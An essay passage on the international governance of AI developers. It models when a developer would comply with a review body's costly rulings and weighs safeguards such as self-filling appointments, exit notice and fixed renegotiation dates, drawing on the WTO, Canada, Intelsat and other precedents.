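Suppose a review body makes a ruling that costs one party c. If the party obeys, it pays c now and keeps the benefits of membership, worth b in every later period. If it defies the ruling, it saves c but the other members shut it out for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. The benefits it would lose are then worth bδ + bδ² + bδ³ and so on, which adds up to b × δ/(1 − δ). It therefore obeys as long as

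c ≤ b × δ/(1 − δ)

| Case | Highest cost it accepts |
|---|---|
| b = 10, δ = 0.9 | 90 |
| b = 10, δ = 0.5 | 10 |
| δ = 0.9, and b falls from 10 by a fifth each period | 26 |
| b = 10, δ = 0.9, but the others exclude it only half the time | 45 |

A growing lead lowers b, because b includes only what the other members can take away. They might offer a developer market access, chips, and assurance that its rivals follow the same rules. A developer without close rivals needs less assurance, and customers who cannot replace its system will hesitate to shut it out. If the developer expects its lead to keep growing, it will expect b to keep shrinking, as in the third row.

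Fast progress may lower δ. Suppose a developer would normally give next year a weight of 0.95, but sees a 40% chance that by then its technology will have made the other members' penalties harmless. The weight falls to 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and with b = 10 the developer accepts a cost of only about 13. Progress could also raise δ, because if AI makes economies grow quickly, access to other countries' markets will be worth more next year. A developer that fears losing control of its own models also has more reason to preserve the review body.

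The body's other rulings also affect how much a developer will accept. If the developer expects to lose 30 in a ruling once every ten periods, its average benefit falls from 10 to 7, and the most it will accept falls from 90 to 63. This is another argument for a short list of reserved decisions.

The WTO did not meet the condition, because the United States kept its membership rights while it ignored the ruling on its Chinese tariffs. The United States had little to lose, apart from the chance that others would block its own cases in the same way. Anthropic risked only its reputation when it dropped the pledge. The problem in Canada was not the condition but that the federal cabinet no longer found the power worth using, although the provinces would presumably have obeyed.

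### Which safeguards would have helped?

Six safeguards come up most often. None has been tested on an international body that can overrule an AI developer, but most have some track record elsewhere.

| Safeguard | Canada | WTO | Anthropic | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular compulsory use | Perhaps | No | No | Good, in EU merger control |
| Appointments that fill themselves | No | Yes | No | Good, at the International Court of Justice |
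| Separate funding | No | No | No | Good, at the UN's patent agency |
| Notice before exit | No | No | A little | Mixed |
| Fixed date for renegotiation | No | No | No | Mixed |
| Benefits that stop on exit | No | Only if they also stop on defiance | Yes, if it had had any | Some, in the EU |

Canada's federal government received every provincial law but never had to rule on any. If it had been required to approve or reject each one and give reasons, an occasional rejection would have seemed more normal. The European Commission rules on hundreds of mergers a year and prohibits very few, yet companies take its review seriously. But routine review does not guarantee that the reviewer will be willing to refuse. The US government approved even internet domains it disliked until it gave up its root-zone role in 2016. Heavy use of a power can also provoke resistance, as it did in western Canada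 and, according to the United States, at the WTO. A review body should probably make many small decisions and few dramatic ones.

Rules that keep seats filled without every member's consent would have helped the WTO most. Judges of the International Court of Justice stay in office until their successors arrive, and the permanent members of the Security Council have no veto when it votes on candidates. Under the UN's standard arbitration rules, an outside authority names an arbitrator if one side refuses to. With either kind of rule, the United States could not have emptied the Appellate Body by withholding consent. It might have ignored the rulings or left the WTO, but it would have had to do so openly. The Oversight Board avoids vacancies by recruiting its own members, although a group that chooses its successors can lose touch with the people it is meant to protect.

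Separate funding protects a body against lack of money, which did not cause any of the three failures. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and trademarks, earns over nine-tenths of its income from applicants' fees, so no single government can cut off the money it needs. An AI body could charge a fee for every model it reviews. But a dominant developer would then pay most of its budget, much as Meta pays for the Oversight Board, so the body would need reserves or other contributors.

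Notice before exit gives the other members time to respond. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, and after talks with the United States it suspended its withdrawal in June with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to wait only for that last day. The notice period had delayed the withdrawal by almost ten years but did not prevent it. For an AI developer, three months would be longer than the typical lead on Epoch's index, so customers could prepare alternatives. But a notice rule does not stop a member from staying and obstructing, as the United States did at the WTO.

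A fixed date for renegotiation helped Intelsat's members take management away from Comsat, although several years late. Having a fixed date worked out badly for a WTO agreement on digital trade. Since 1998 members had regularly renewed a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads and streaming. The promise lapsed in March 2026 because they could not agree to renew it, the Mail & Guardian reports. By May, 60 members had agreed to ban these duties permanently among themselves. A later two-day meeting of the WTO's General Council ended without a decision on the issue, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

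The difference was that, without an agreement, Intelsat's interim rules stayed in force while the WTO's promise expired. An AI treaty should follow Intelsat's approach. To discourage the host state from stalling, it could also automatically cut that state's share of the votes by a few percentage points for every year of delay. This is only an idea, and the host state would certainly resist it.

Benefits that stop on exit raise b directly. Britain lost its automatic access to the EU's single market when it left, and the WTO's interim arrangement offers binding appeals only to states that join. But members also need to withdraw some benefits from a state that stays but disobeys. In 2021 the EU gave itself the power to retaliate against states that block a WTO ruling by appealing to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body. It considered using this power against Indonesia in the nickel dispute,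 but is not known to have imposed any penalty.

For AI, the pooled markets and chip embargoes that could supply such a penalty are still proposals. They would work best if members agreed on them while customers can still switch to a rival developer.
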